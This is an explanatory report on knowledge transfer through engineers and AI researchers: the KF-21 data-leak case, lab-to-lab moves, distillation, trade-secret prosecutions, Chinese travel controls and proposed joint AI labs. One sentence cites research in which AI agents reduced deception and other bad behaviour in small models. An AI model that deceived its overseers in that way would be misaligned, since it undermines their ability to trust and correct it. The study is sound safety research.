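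Indonesia wanted skilled people as much as aircraft. Mariska (2022) reports that Eris Herryanto, a former secretary general of its defence ministry, listed trained staff and infrastructure among the program's goals. South Korea mainly wanted a market for the jet. In The Korea Times' *Indonesia's commitment in KF-21 project faces growing skepticism*, an industry official said that Korea had not really needed Indonesia's money and had hoped that production there would promote the jet abroad.

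The number of Indonesian engineers in Korea rose and fell with relations between the partners. In early 2018, about 80 went home after their government missed a payment. Grevatt reported in *KF-X project on track but concerns grow about Indonesian involvement* that about 100 PTDI technicians were in Korea by the end of 2019, working mainly on aircraft design and manufacturing processes. They left in March 2020 because of Covid-19. Grevatt (2021) reported that 32 were preparing to return that August and that Korea expected about 100 by the end of the year. By February 2024, only about a dozen were at the plant.

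### What the engineers could see

A KAI engineer anonymously admitted to Defense News that the Indonesians could not see much of the technology, especially the parts that came from the United States (*Is South Korea's future fighter jet partnership with Indonesia falling apart*, 2018). The engineer said it was reasonable for them to feel restricted when their country was paying a fifth of the cost. American engineers working at KAI's headquarters worried that the Indonesians might pick up American technology.

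South Korea could not lift these limits on its own. The KF-21 uses American engines and other American technology, and a foreign company needs a US export licence to pass such technology to a third country. The three governments therefore made a Technical Assistance Agreement that listed what Indonesia could receive. According to Herryanto, it covered 120 of the program's 129 technologies in late 2022. The other nine still needed American approval, without which Indonesia could not build or export the jet independently.

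The United States had restricted foreign staff at Los Alamos and Montreal, in projects that it led or supplied with materials. It was only a supplier to the KF-21 program and had no share in it, yet it had more influence than Indonesia over what Indonesian secondees could learn. KAI had been in a similar position when it developed an earlier jet, the T-50 trainer, with American help and did not immediately get the licences it needed.

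The restrictions also made Indonesia doubt that the project was worth the money. In May 2018 its defence ministry said it was renegotiating to clarify what the country would gain. A spokesman complained that the contract barred Indonesia from selling the jet abroad or making some of its parts, and that American intervention was holding back the research.

### The USB drives

On 17 January 2024 an Indonesian engineer tried to take a USB drive out of KAI's plant but was stopped at a security checkpoint (Overt Defense, *Indonesian Engineers Under Investigation For Alleged KF-21 Data Theft*, 2024). A government official told Yang (*49 Types of Data Leaked from KAI... Including US-Related Documents*) that investigators had found 49 types of document, some about American export licences. South Korea reported the discovery to the US government on 30 January, before US officials could learn of it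 from another source.

KAI played the matter down, saying that most of the files seemed to be general documents and that nobody had yet found a military secret among them. The investigators suspected that someone inside the company had helped the engineers. TurDef's *ROK Accuses Indonesia of Stealing KF-21 Boramae’s Data* says they suspected this because the Indonesians could enter only certain parts of the plant.

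South Korean authorities barred the suspects from leaving the country during the investigation. Indonesia's foreign ministry confirmed in March that two PTDI employees were under investigation. According to Antara News' *Indonesia monitors probe on KF-21 jet data leak against two engineers*, the ministry said that the two were not in detention and that both countries understood the project's rules and working procedures. The number under investigation later rose to five.

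In February the Defense Acquisition Program Administration (DAPA), South Korea's arms procurement agency, asked the police to take over the investigation. Yang's *Why Is the Investigation into KF-21 Confidential Leak Delayed?* reports that by May the police had about eight drives and still could not open encrypted files on some of them. An official also complained that investigators could not get into the Indonesians' phones, because they had all switched to foreign-made ones at home during the pandemic. The encryption is more suspicious than the new phones, since the engineers had been living in Indonesia for more than a year and could have replaced their phones for ordinary reasons.

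Some in the Korean defence industry wanted to use the affair to end the partnership. One industry official told The Korea Times that the affair raised doubts about Indonesia's reliability whether or not the drive held secrets. The official added that Korea could look for a new partner. Saudi Arabia and Poland had shown interest in working with Korea on weapons. DAPA replied that it had no plans to end the deal.

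Prosecutors decided around the beginning of June 2025 not to put the five engineers on trial. According to Yang, in *Will Indonesia Ultimately Walk Away from the KF-21 Joint Development?*, they cleared the engineers under three laws, which cover defence technology, defence procurement and foreign trade. They suspended the indictment under a fourth, the Unfair Competition Prevention Act, which protects trade secrets. In South Korea, a prosecutor who suspends an indictment thinks someone committed an offence but chooses not to bring charges. The Indonesian foreign ministry's statement, in the Indonesian National Police's *PTDI Technicians Cleared of Fighter Jet Data Theft Allegations in South Korea* (2025), left out the suspension and said that the prosecutors had found no unlawful actions. The five had gone home by then, after more than a year under the travel ban.

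KAI had petitioned for leniency because it wanted to settle the dispute over Indonesia's payments, so the decision not to prosecute is weak evidence that the engineers did nothing wrong. The clearance under the defence laws is better evidence that the files contained no protected military technology, though investigators may never have read the encrypted ones.

### Learning or theft

Investigators believed that the drives held compiled daily reports that the Indonesian engineers had written about their work. If so, at least some of the files recorded what the engineers had learned, and Indonesia had sent them to Korea to learn. An employer who lends out an engineer for two years will expect a written account of the work. But years of daily reports could together describe a large part of a factory's methods, even if no single page contained a secret. The engineers had a right to be in the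 building, but the police still had to decide whether the information in the reports was secret.

The documents about export licences are harder to explain as an engineer's work notes. An engineer could have had a legitimate reason to consult them, but that would not justify taking them out of the plant without permission.

Suppose an engineer learns at KAI that a particular way of curing a composite panel warps it. He can write this in a daily report and carry it out on a drive, where a guard may find it, or he can remember it and tell his colleagues in Indonesia. The lesson and any harm to KAI are the same either way, but only the drive gives the police something to examine. At Los Alamos, a search at the gate would have caught Anthony French's lecture notes, but not what his British colleagues later wrote down from memory. The same difficulty arises in trade-secret cases about AI researchers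 who change employers.

Checking drives is still worthwhile because it protects detailed data fairly well. It is hard to memorize thousands of measurements or a long computer program, and the British bomb team had to repeat experiments because the data was still in America. But these checks do little to protect an engineer's judgment about which design to try first. KAI could have withheld that only by keeping the Indonesians away from the work, as it did with some of the American technology.

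KAI could have avoided part of the dispute by agreeing with PTDI beforehand which notes a secondee could keep, and by having someone review those notes before the secondee left. The Indonesian ministry said that both sides knew the rules, which suggests that some such procedure existed. If it did, the prosecutors' mixed decision suggests that it was unclear about the daily reports.

### Unpaid contributions and a smaller share

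Indonesia paid its first instalment of 50 billion won in 2016 but never again paid a full year's share on time. By October 2023 it was nearly 1 trillion won behind. It then asked to spread the payments until 2034, but South Korea refused because the delay would have disrupted its plans to put the jet into service.

In May 2024 Indonesia offered to pay 600 billion won in total and accept about a third of the technology. DAPA's program head said in The Korea Times (2024) that the agency would adjust how much technology it transferred to match the payment. DAPA approved the reduced payment that August. Daum's *DAPA approves plan to reduce Indonesia's financial contribution to KF-21 fighter project* quotes an official as saying that transfers would stay within 600 billion won, and that Indonesia would have to pay more if the technology and the prototype were together worth more than that. The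 South Korean government and KAI would cover the shortfall.

The arrears explain nearly all of this reduction. The cut of 1 trillion won roughly equalled the amount overdue, and the partners had been arguing about money long before anyone found a USB drive. A DAPA official told Yang, for *KF-21, Did Only Technology Leak Without Payment?*, that the agency considered the two matters "completely separate". DAPA had an interest in keeping them apart, but the dates support its position.

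The investigation mostly affected the timing of the revised agreement. The two governments did not sign it until June 2025, ten months after DAPA approved it and days after the prosecutors' decision. *Korea, Indonesia finalize deal to cut Jakarta's KF-21 contribution* (Hwang, 2025) attributes the delay to the dispute over the engineers, and Asia Business Daily reports that Indonesia had been reluctant to discuss the revision while its staff were under investigation.

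An investigator suggested to Yang that Indonesia might have taken the technology first and then demanded to pay less for it. This is possible, but Indonesia's arrears had begun years earlier, and nobody has shown that the engineers brought home enough to replace what their government gave up. The limits on access may have contributed more to the arrears than any leak did, because a government that thinks its engineers are learning too little has less reason to pay. A shortage of money does not fully explain the arrears, since in 2022 Indonesia found $8.1 billion for 42 French Rafale fighters.

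Indonesia finished paying its reduced share by June 2026. Defensemirror's *Korean Government to Transfer One of Six KF-21 Fighter Jet Prototype* (2026) gives the breakdown of what it was to receive:

| Item | Value (billion won) |
|---|---|
| The fifth prototype | 350 |
| Technology transfer and research staff | 174.2 |
| Development data | 75.8 |

The prototype accounts for more than half of the total. The original deal also included one, and if it was worth the same then, the value left for everything else fell by four-fifths, from 1.25 trillion won to 250 billion, while Indonesia's payment fell by almost two-thirds. This comparison is rough because the original deal also included the right to build the jets. According to KED Global, a DAPA official warned in 2025 that choosing a prototype would reduce the technology transferred by an equivalent amount.

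On 29 June 2026 Indonesia confirmed that it would not build the KF-21 (Satam, 2026, *Indonesia Won’t Produce the KF-21 Locally*). It might still buy finished jets and had been discussing 16. But officials told Chavez (2026, *Indonesia drops KF-21 co-production plans, eying stock warplanes instead*) that existing suppliers with better offers of technology were more likely to win orders. Indonesia was considering another 24 Rafales, and in April it had signed a loan scheme to buy 48 Turkish KAAN fighters. In July Indonesia and South Korea were still working out how to hand over the KF-21 prototype.

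South Korea has become more careful about what it offers other customers. Korea JoongAng Daily's *KF-21 draws interest from UAE, Poland and Philippines* (2026) describes an emerging policy of supplying aircraft and basic documents while keeping the combat software and the radar's source code. This protects the parts that a buyer would find hardest to reconstruct from the aircraft. The policy suits customers better than partners, because a country that buys finished jets has less reason to station engineers in the factory for years. Even so, a Korean diplomat said in September that South Korea remained open to developing other weapons with Indonesia and that the experience had strengthened mutual trust (Indra, 2026, *South Korea open to future defense co-development with Jakarta*).

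### What Indonesia's aircraft industry gained

The Indonesian government and PTDI have promised that their investment in people and facilities for the KF-21 will not go to waste, as Santosa (2026) reports in *Indonesia to buy KF-21 directly from South Korea, drops FAL plan*. Indonesia's ambassador in Seoul also praised the knowledge transfer. Neither statement includes an example of something PTDI can do now that it could not do before, and both come from people who have to defend the spending.

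Working on design and manufacturing probably taught the engineers something about building a modern fighter's structure, but interruptions limited what they could learn. They seem to have missed the final assembly of the first prototype, which KAI unveiled in April 2021 while they were still in Indonesia. They were back for some of the flight testing, and in June 2023 an Indonesian air force pilot flew in a prototype with a Korean pilot. The engineers still had little access to the American technology.

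PTDI will also not get the planned KF-21 production line, where the returnees could have practised and taught others, whereas the Soviet-trained steelworkers in China went on using the machines they had learned on. Some of the Indonesians' skills should carry over to other aircraft, especially if a future supplier gives PTDI parts to make. They could also help their government judge suppliers' offers, since they have seen which technologies a fighter program depends on and which a partner tends to hold back. That would be a real gain, though much less than Indonesia hoped for in 2016.

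South Korea's own history suggests that those hopes were too high for a ten-year secondment scheme. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, the country spent 25 years learning to build a fighter, yet it still makes only about 65 percent of the KF-21 at home and relies on an American engine design.

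## AI researchers who move between frontier laboratories and countries

The Indonesian engineers in the KF-21 dispute had jobs waiting at home with the employer that had sent them abroad to learn. Most AI researchers who carry skills between laboratories or countries have instead changed jobs, and their old employers did not expect them back. Their moves are the closest evidence for what a secondee might bring home from a joint AI laboratory, but they probably make the transfer look easier than it would be. Someone changing jobs can choose a laboratory with plenty of money and computing power and can persuade former colleagues to come too, while a secondee has to work with whatever the home program has.

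### Who stayed and who went back

The best counts cover Chinese researchers in the United States. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed 100 of them for six years. They started with 675 researchers who had papers at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts about a fifth of submissions, and selected those who had a first degree from China and were doing research at American institutions. By late 2025, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones, and three were elsewhere.

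That is close to the usual rate for Chinese doctoral students, about 90 percent of whom have historically stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang had reason to expect a lower figure, because since 2018 Chinese researchers have faced long visa delays and searches of their phones and laptops, and American prosecutors have brought a series of cases against them, many of which failed.

The few who left took influential jobs. Two founded companies, two became leaders at large technology firms, and five became professors at top Chinese universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, was lead author on widely cited papers as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2023 he started Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are now among the strongest that anyone can download. Counting returnees is therefore a poor way to measure how much capability moved, because one who builds a successful laboratory may matter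 more than several others.

Fewer Chinese researchers may now be going to the United States. Between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, Chinese institutions' share of the sampled authors rose from 11 to 28 percent, while American institutions' share fell from 59 to 42 percent. Researchers who never leave China can't bring knowledge back from abroad, and China may need that knowledge less and less.

The careers of researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, give some support to this idea. Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (April 2025) traced the careers of the 223 people who wrote the laboratory's first five papers. Only 24 percent had any American ties, and 63 percent of those had spent just one year in the United States. Johnston and Zegart's June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covers seven papers and 356 authors. Of the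 271 whose affiliations they could find, 145 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. The same was true of at least ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, though these ten may still have learned from colleagues who had been abroad.

The update also found that 70.3 percent of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. This figure and Carnegie's 10 percent come from different samples. Sheehan and Zhuang tracked people who were working in America, while Johnston and Zegart started with people who had written DeepSeek's papers and were always likely to be in China. The Carnegie figure is the better guide to how many people return, while the DeepSeek figures give a better idea of how much one successful laboratory relied on returnees.

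Johnston and Zegart found 80 authors with an American affiliation and called them the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations each. The median for all the authors was 681, but the two figures are not comparable because a few famous researchers can raise an average a lot without changing a median. Good researchers are also more likely to get a place abroad, as with the senior Chinese physicists at Dubna, so the citations do not show what these researchers learned in America. An affiliation with an American university also does not show that someone has seen how a frontier laboratory trains its models.

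Zegart and Johnston's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI Talent Base* describes returning researchers as a key mechanism of "strategic knowledge transfer". That is plausible, but a record of where people worked cannot show what they learned there or whether it was useful later.

### Choosing experiments and keeping runs alive

Developers make a large language model by repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, while the model processes an enormous amount of text. The work takes weeks or months on hundreds or thousands of chips. Textbooks and papers explain the general method, but they help less with deciding which changes to test, or with working out whether a bad result comes from a bad idea, a programming error or a faulty cable.

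Yi Tay co-led PaLM 2, one of Google's main language models, according to Latent Space's *The 10,000x Yolo Researcher Metagame*. He then left to help found Reka, a start-up that had to build everything from scratch. His March 2024 account, *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness as a startup*, describes what was hard about it.

A large company can search for a good design systematically. It trains many small models, keeps the best designs, and repeats the test at larger sizes, perhaps from 1 billion parameters to 8, 64 and then 300 billion. Reka did not have enough computing power for this. The team made only a few short trial runs before training its 21-billion-parameter model, and often changed many settings at once. Tay calls these "Yolo" runs, after the slang for "you only live once". He says they worked because he and several colleagues had developed good intuition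 in earlier jobs, and that "a strong prior helps to significantly cut down the search space".

An experienced researcher can avoid many trial runs, each of which uses expensive chips. Suppose a team must choose six settings, each with five plausible values. That gives 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. If experience reduces the plausible values to two for each setting, only 2⁶, or 64, remain. No laboratory tests every combination, and a wrong hunch could rule out the best one.

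Intuition of this kind should therefore help most in a home program that is short of computing power, because a laboratory with chips to spare can find many of the same answers by trial and error. A program with almost no chips would gain little, since the researcher still needs enough of them to train the final model.

Keeping a training run going also takes skill and some stamina. The introduction to *The 10,000x Yolo Researcher Metagame* warns that a job may fail at four on a Saturday morning, and that some researchers would leave it until Monday. Reka rented clusters of chips from several companies. Some clusters failed every few hours, while others were stable but stored data so slowly that attempts to save the model's progress timed out. One supplier accidentally deleted a saved model. Training could also slow sharply when a colleague started copying large files.

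Reka's engineers wrote their own monitoring tools and installed their own file system. Tay found that each cluster had different faults and needed different repairs, even when clusters came from the same supplier. A returning secondee who knew every weakness of the host's machines would have learned how to look for weaknesses, but would still have to find the ones at home from scratch.

Tay says Reka matched Google's Gemini Pro and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in less than a year. Both companies already had better models by then. Tay was also promoting his own company and had every reason to credit its team. Still, his explanation fits the small number of trials, and he freely admits how much the team did not know.

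### Mistral's first five months

The French company Mistral AI is an even quicker example. In the spring of 2023, Arthur Mensch left DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix left Meta to start the company in Paris. They released their first model, Mistral 7B, about five months later, on 27 September. In its paper on the model, the company reported better scores than Meta's Llama 2 13B, a model nearly twice the size, on every benchmark tested.

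Like Lew Kowarski with the French reactor, the founders were building something close to what they had already built for someone else. Lample and Lacroix had helped create the first Llama model at Meta, and Mensch had worked on a DeepMind study of how to divide a fixed amount of computing between making a model larger and training it on more text.

But Meta had published the design of Llama, and DeepMind had published the study, so outsiders could have started from the same place. DeepSeek, which began in July 2023 and released its first models that November, apparently did nearly as well without founders from an American frontier laboratory. Its parent company, a Chinese investment fund, already owned thousands of suitable chips and employed engineers who knew how to use them, whereas Mistral had to arrange for both. These differences make it impossible to say how many months the Mistral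 founders' experience saved. People also remember the companies that succeeded, and nobody has counted the teams of former Google or Meta researchers that raised money and produced nothing notable.

### What Tay had to leave at Google

Tay left Google's chips and the people who maintained them behind when he went to Reka. He had trained models only on TPUs, which Google designs for itself, and at Reka he had to use Nvidia's graphics processors. He was astonished by how often they failed. At Google, he and his colleagues had once accidentally left a training run going for a month, and it never crashed. He suspects that the hardware team was responsible for much of this reliability and may have shielded him from knowing how often things went wrong.

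The British had a similar gap in their knowledge after Los Alamos, where none of them had worked on plutonium metallurgy. Google had specialists for the hardware, so Tay had no reason to learn about it and nobody needed to keep him away from it. In a large laboratory, the ordinary division of labour can limit what a secondee takes home about as well as deliberate compartmentalisation.

He also lost access to Google's code, much of it written by some of the field's best-known researchers. His favourite programs for training models were available outside the company, but they had little support there and were awkward for colleagues who had never worked at Google. Reka chose PyTorch, a more widely used set of tools. Tay spent his first few months struggling with software that most programmers outside Google use every day. He had to write a converter to change how one program divided a model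 among the chips, a conversion that Google's code had always done for him.

A researcher who moves also has to leave behind the training data and the rest of the team. A company can rebuild a data collection, but cleaning and selecting text is slow, and laboratories don't disclose how they do it. Hiring is easier if former colleagues want to come. Reka and Mistral each had several people with experience of training large models. A lone secondee returning to a program with no such people would have to train some or work without them.

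Tay's own career then came to somewhat resemble a secondment. In *Returning to Google DeepMind*, he announces that he is going back after a year and a half and will report to his previous manager. He brought back knowledge of PyTorch, Nvidia's chips and other systems outside Google. Google regained a former employee with experience that few of his colleagues there would have had, though it had not lent him to Reka and could not have counted on his return.

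### Papers, downloads and distillation

Know-how also reaches a rival without anyone changing jobs, because researchers publish papers and often write them with people in the other country. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that Microsoft had shared credit with Chinese organisations on at least 92 important papers since 2018. Anyone can read these papers, but the co-authors probably also learned things they did not write down.

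A home program can also download an *open-weight* model, one whose developer has published its weights. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, anyone may use and modify the V4 model that DeepSeek released in April 2026. Many American start-ups already build on Chinese open-weight models. Engineers can study and adapt the finished model, but the weights don't include the failed experiments or the data behind it, so they are of limited help in building the next one.

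*Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The weaker laboratory sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. It needs access to the stronger model, which it can often buy, but does not need to know how that model was trained. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the White House's science and technology office has accused foreign organisations, mainly Chinese ones, of doing this on a large scale.

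Sources in a Reuters report of November 2026, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, disagreed about how much distillation had helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An unnamed American official said Washington considered it the main reason, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. All three had an interest in the answer, and none could easily have separated the effect of distillation from that of skilled staff.

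Chinese laboratories are close behind. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and author, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. The gap depends on the task. In October the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. Both figures understate the leading laboratories' advantage, because those laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released.

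Chinese developers have managed this with much less computing power. Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, had about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. This compares two sites, not the countries' total capacity, but it gives some idea of the difference.

Skilled people, many of them trained in America, could be making up for the missing chips, but distillation, good training at home or efficient methods copied from published papers would produce the same pattern. Moonshot has a founder trained in America, access to everyone else's publications and, according to American security agencies, a history of distilling American models. Its three-month lag results from all of these and from its chips.

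American companies also lag, which makes the figures even harder to interpret. Raschka calculates that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind. Amazon can hire from the leading laboratories without anyone needing a visa, and it has far more chips than Moonshot. It may have put less effort into open models, or kept better ones for itself. Even so, access to experienced people and computing power did not bring it closer to the front than a Chinese start-up.

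A fairer test would compare Chinese laboratories that have similar chips and access to foreign models but differ in whether they employ returnees. Giorcelli and Li could make roughly this comparison among steel plants because accidents of delivery decided which plants received training. AI researchers choose where they work, and the best researchers tend to choose the most promising laboratories, so a simple comparison would overstate what returnees contribute.

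### When AI systems do the work

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading laboratories, so some of the tacit skill in training models may be passing into tools, as the skill of running PCR passed into a machine that any laboratory can buy. AI agents are now well suited to several of the jobs that took up Tay's time in 2023, such as learning unfamiliar tools, converting a model between formats, or watching a run overnight and restarting it. A researcher who moves today can probably rebuild a lost tool much faster if they can describe what it did.

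AI agents that write code increase the value of knowing what worked. Suppose a secondee remembers that a certain way of filtering data improved a model. In 2023 the home team might have needed weeks to write and test the software. If an AI agent can now write it in an afternoon, a sentence of advice is worth more than before, and the ability to write the code by hand is worth less.

AI systems can also make some of these choices, at least where success is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, in small models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The agents could test each idea cheaply and get a score. Anyone choosing the settings for a model that costs many millions to train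 has far fewer chances to learn from mistakes.

AI models still seem weak at judgment about work that is hard to measure. Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and found in November 2026 that none met its standard for employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings. The skills they lacked are much the same ones Tay relied on when Reka could afford only a few runs. Models may soon acquire them, given how quickly other abilities have improved, but for now a laboratory gains these skills mainly by employing people who have them.

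If more of the skill moves into AI systems, what a secondee can take home will depend on who controls those systems. A researcher who has spent two years directing a host's unreleased model will be less capable without it, and the host can end access the day they leave. If both sides can buy the same model, the secondee can keep using it at home, but the home program could have bought it without sending anyone.

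### Employment contracts and trade secrets

Companies mostly try to delay departing staff from joining competitors. A *non-compete* clause bars employees from working for a competitor for a set period after they leave, during which their knowledge goes out of date. California, where several of the leading laboratories are based, does not enforce these clauses, which is one reason people move so freely there. British law allows them if they are reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was paying some staff in Britain not to work for rivals for up to a year after they left. Employers in China can impose non-competes of up to two years if they pay compensation.

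The best open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a researcher who waits a year between jobs knows much less about what the former employer is doing, but still has good judgment and useful contacts. Waiting periods would suit secondees less well, because the home employer has already gone without them for the length of the posting and wants them back at work.

Trade-secret law deals with what a departing employee copies, and companies have begun to use it against one another. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, accusing him of taking confidential files. The next month it also sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI was hiring xAI's staff to get its secrets, which OpenAI denied. An employee's general skill is not a trade secret, so a company making such a claim has to show that its former employees took something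 more specific.

The best-known criminal case also centered on files. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to Voice of America's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then founded his own AI company in Shanghai. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer. Police arrested him in March 2024, and a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

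Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that a federal judge threw out part of the conviction on 20 August 2026. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* explains that the judge upheld the conviction for theft but acquitted Ding of espionage. The judge found that the theft had been "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and that the evidence did not prove Ding had intentionally worked with the Chinese government. Prosecutors had pointed to his application to a talent program in Shanghai and his remarks to investors about China's national policies.

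The American government still treated the case as a matter of state. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, as well as an investment firm called MiraclePlus and three funds connected with it, under a 2023 law on significant thefts of American trade secrets. Americans may not buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing against the rest of the conviction.

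Ding tried to take documents about the kind of system that Tay had been unable to bring with him. Had Ding's company lasted, it would still have needed the chips and a team who could run them, and Tay's experience suggests that getting these would have been much harder than reading the files. Ding's case is better evidence of how governments respond to a suspected leak than of how much a leaker can achieve. Tay, who gave prosecutors no reason to object, apparently took no documents and still helped produce a good model within a year.

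Security specialists also seem to worry more about stolen files than about what staff remember. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and research what would best protect AI systems. The resulting agenda includes vetting staff who have access to sensitive AI capabilities, but not as one of its ten most important measures. Those ten do include special hardware to protect a model's weights, and encryption to protect weights, code and data while a model is running. This ranking is reasonable if the main fear is theft of a finished model, but the two technical measures offer less protection against someone who is allowed into the laboratory and remembers what they saw.

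### China's controls on travel

China has gone further than any company by restricting where its leading researchers may travel. In 2025 the authorities advised prominent AI founders and researchers not to visit the United States. By May 2026 they were requiring some people at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get official approval before travelling abroad, according to Bloomberg reporting carried by ThePrint in *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026). Officials choose people for their importance to the country, not just for their seniority or employer. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that top researchers have had to hand their passports to their employers.

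The Chinese government already controlled the travel of nuclear scientists and executives of state companies, so it was extending an old practice to AI. It had also recently faced the loss of Manus, an AI company that started in China and moved to Singapore, which Meta had agreed to buy for $2 billion. Beijing demanded that Meta undo the purchase and barred two of the founders from leaving the country during its investigation. People familiar with the travel rules told Bloomberg that the rules were not necessarily connected with Manus, but that preventing leaks of technology was an important aim.

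In September Bloomberg reported that the controls had been extended to families. According to *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), the spouses and children of some AI and semiconductor executives now need approval even for short trips. It is unclear whether this applies to the families of everyone on the list, and the government has not banned all travel. A researcher whose family must stay in China has a strong reason to return from a trip, so the rule may be meant partly to prevent defections.

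A published regulation that took effect on 15 September is narrower than these controls. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026) says the authorities may stop people from leaving the country if they have broken rules on exports or technology trade in a way that may threaten industrial or technological security. Song and Guan, two lawyers who analysed the regulation, stress that it requires an actual violation and that nobody can lose the right to travel solely because of their occupation or employer. The approvals Bloomberg describes apply to people because of their work, so they must rest on other powers or on informal pressure.

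Officials may interpret the regulation broadly. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that it gives China a "wide remit" and that outsiders will understand it only once there are cases (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). Dylan Loh, of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, said the rules signal that China will act to prevent leaks. Researchers who do not know what counts as a violation may decide to stay home.

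American restrictions have mostly concerned who can enter the country. ICAS's *Coming Home* describes a new fee on applications for H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire foreign specialists. China introduced a competing visa in October 2025 that lets scientists and engineers come without an employer's sponsorship. The sociologist Yu Xie reported that Chinese universities regard the American changes as "a gift from Trump". The Star reports that many Chinese researchers already in the United States avoid trips abroad because they fear officials will not let them back in. Entry restrictions can therefore also discourage researchers from going home, though they may persuade others to leave for good.

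These controls are the most direct evidence in frontier AI that a state will keep its people at home to prevent a rival from learning from them. China has imposed them even though its companies may find it harder to recruit ambitious engineers, and some engineers may leave earlier in their careers, before they become important enough to need permission. But the government is worried about researchers who might stay abroad or sell a company to foreigners. It might think differently about a secondee who keeps a Chinese employer and comes back with something useful.

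In CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, an analyst at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, expects that famous researchers and founders will often still find ways to cross borders, while students and mid-career engineers will move less. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li said. China's approval list instead restricts the people at the top, and anyone on it would need the same permission to take up a post in a laboratory abroad.

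## Proposed joint AI laboratories and their rules on staff

Many joint AI laboratories have been proposed, and China's travel controls could keep its researchers from joining them. The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, counted 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that have used the label "CERN for AI", according to *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Some of the proposed laboratories would only test models, while others would build them.

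One plan for a joint laboratory to build frontier models would bar staff who leave from doing similar work elsewhere. Other such plans present the staff's eventual return home as a reason to set up the laboratory.

### One laboratory for the whole world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest rules. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. MAGIC would be the only place in the world where anyone could legally develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban all other training runs above a computing limit, for which the paper suggests 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The laboratory would be in a neutral country such as Singapore, and its sensitive systems would be cut off from outside networks.

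MAGIC's scientists would have to pass strict background checks and accept monitoring of their private lives, and their work would be compartmentalized. They would sign non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison, and non-compete clauses would bar them from similar AI projects after they left.

The non-compete clause would hardly matter if the worldwide ban held, because a returning scientist would have no lawful frontier project at home to join. It would matter if a member government cheated or withdrew, but that government would badly want the skills of its former MAGIC staff and would have little reason to punish them for using those skills on its behalf.

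Returnees could also weaken the ban. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that MAGIC might invent ways to get the same ability from smaller models, and that other developers could use these methods to make the largest models much stronger. They therefore propose vetting research before sharing it, even with researchers from member countries. But a returnee who remembered such a method could still help a home program build a better model without exceeding the legal limit on computation.

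The proposal admits that a single laboratory might be slow to innovate and that open membership conflicts with security. It suggests that many countries could join the ban while only a few took part in the most advanced research. Countries left out of that research would have to give up their own frontier work without getting any trained staff in return.

Several later plans also favour one closely guarded project. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, calls for merging the frontier efforts into a single, highly secure one. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) takes lessons from the laboratories that handle the most dangerous viruses. The comparison works well for model weights, which a laboratory can keep inside the building much as it would a virus, but less well for what the staff remember.

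The research organisation Forethought published another proposal, *An international project to develop AGI*, in January 2026. It draws heavily on Intelsat, the international consortium that built a global network of communications satellites. It argues that most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly and from making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. These two aims favour different rules on staff, because a monopoly is easier to keep if few people know how to build the models, but other members can restrain the leading country more easily if they have people who could do the work without it.

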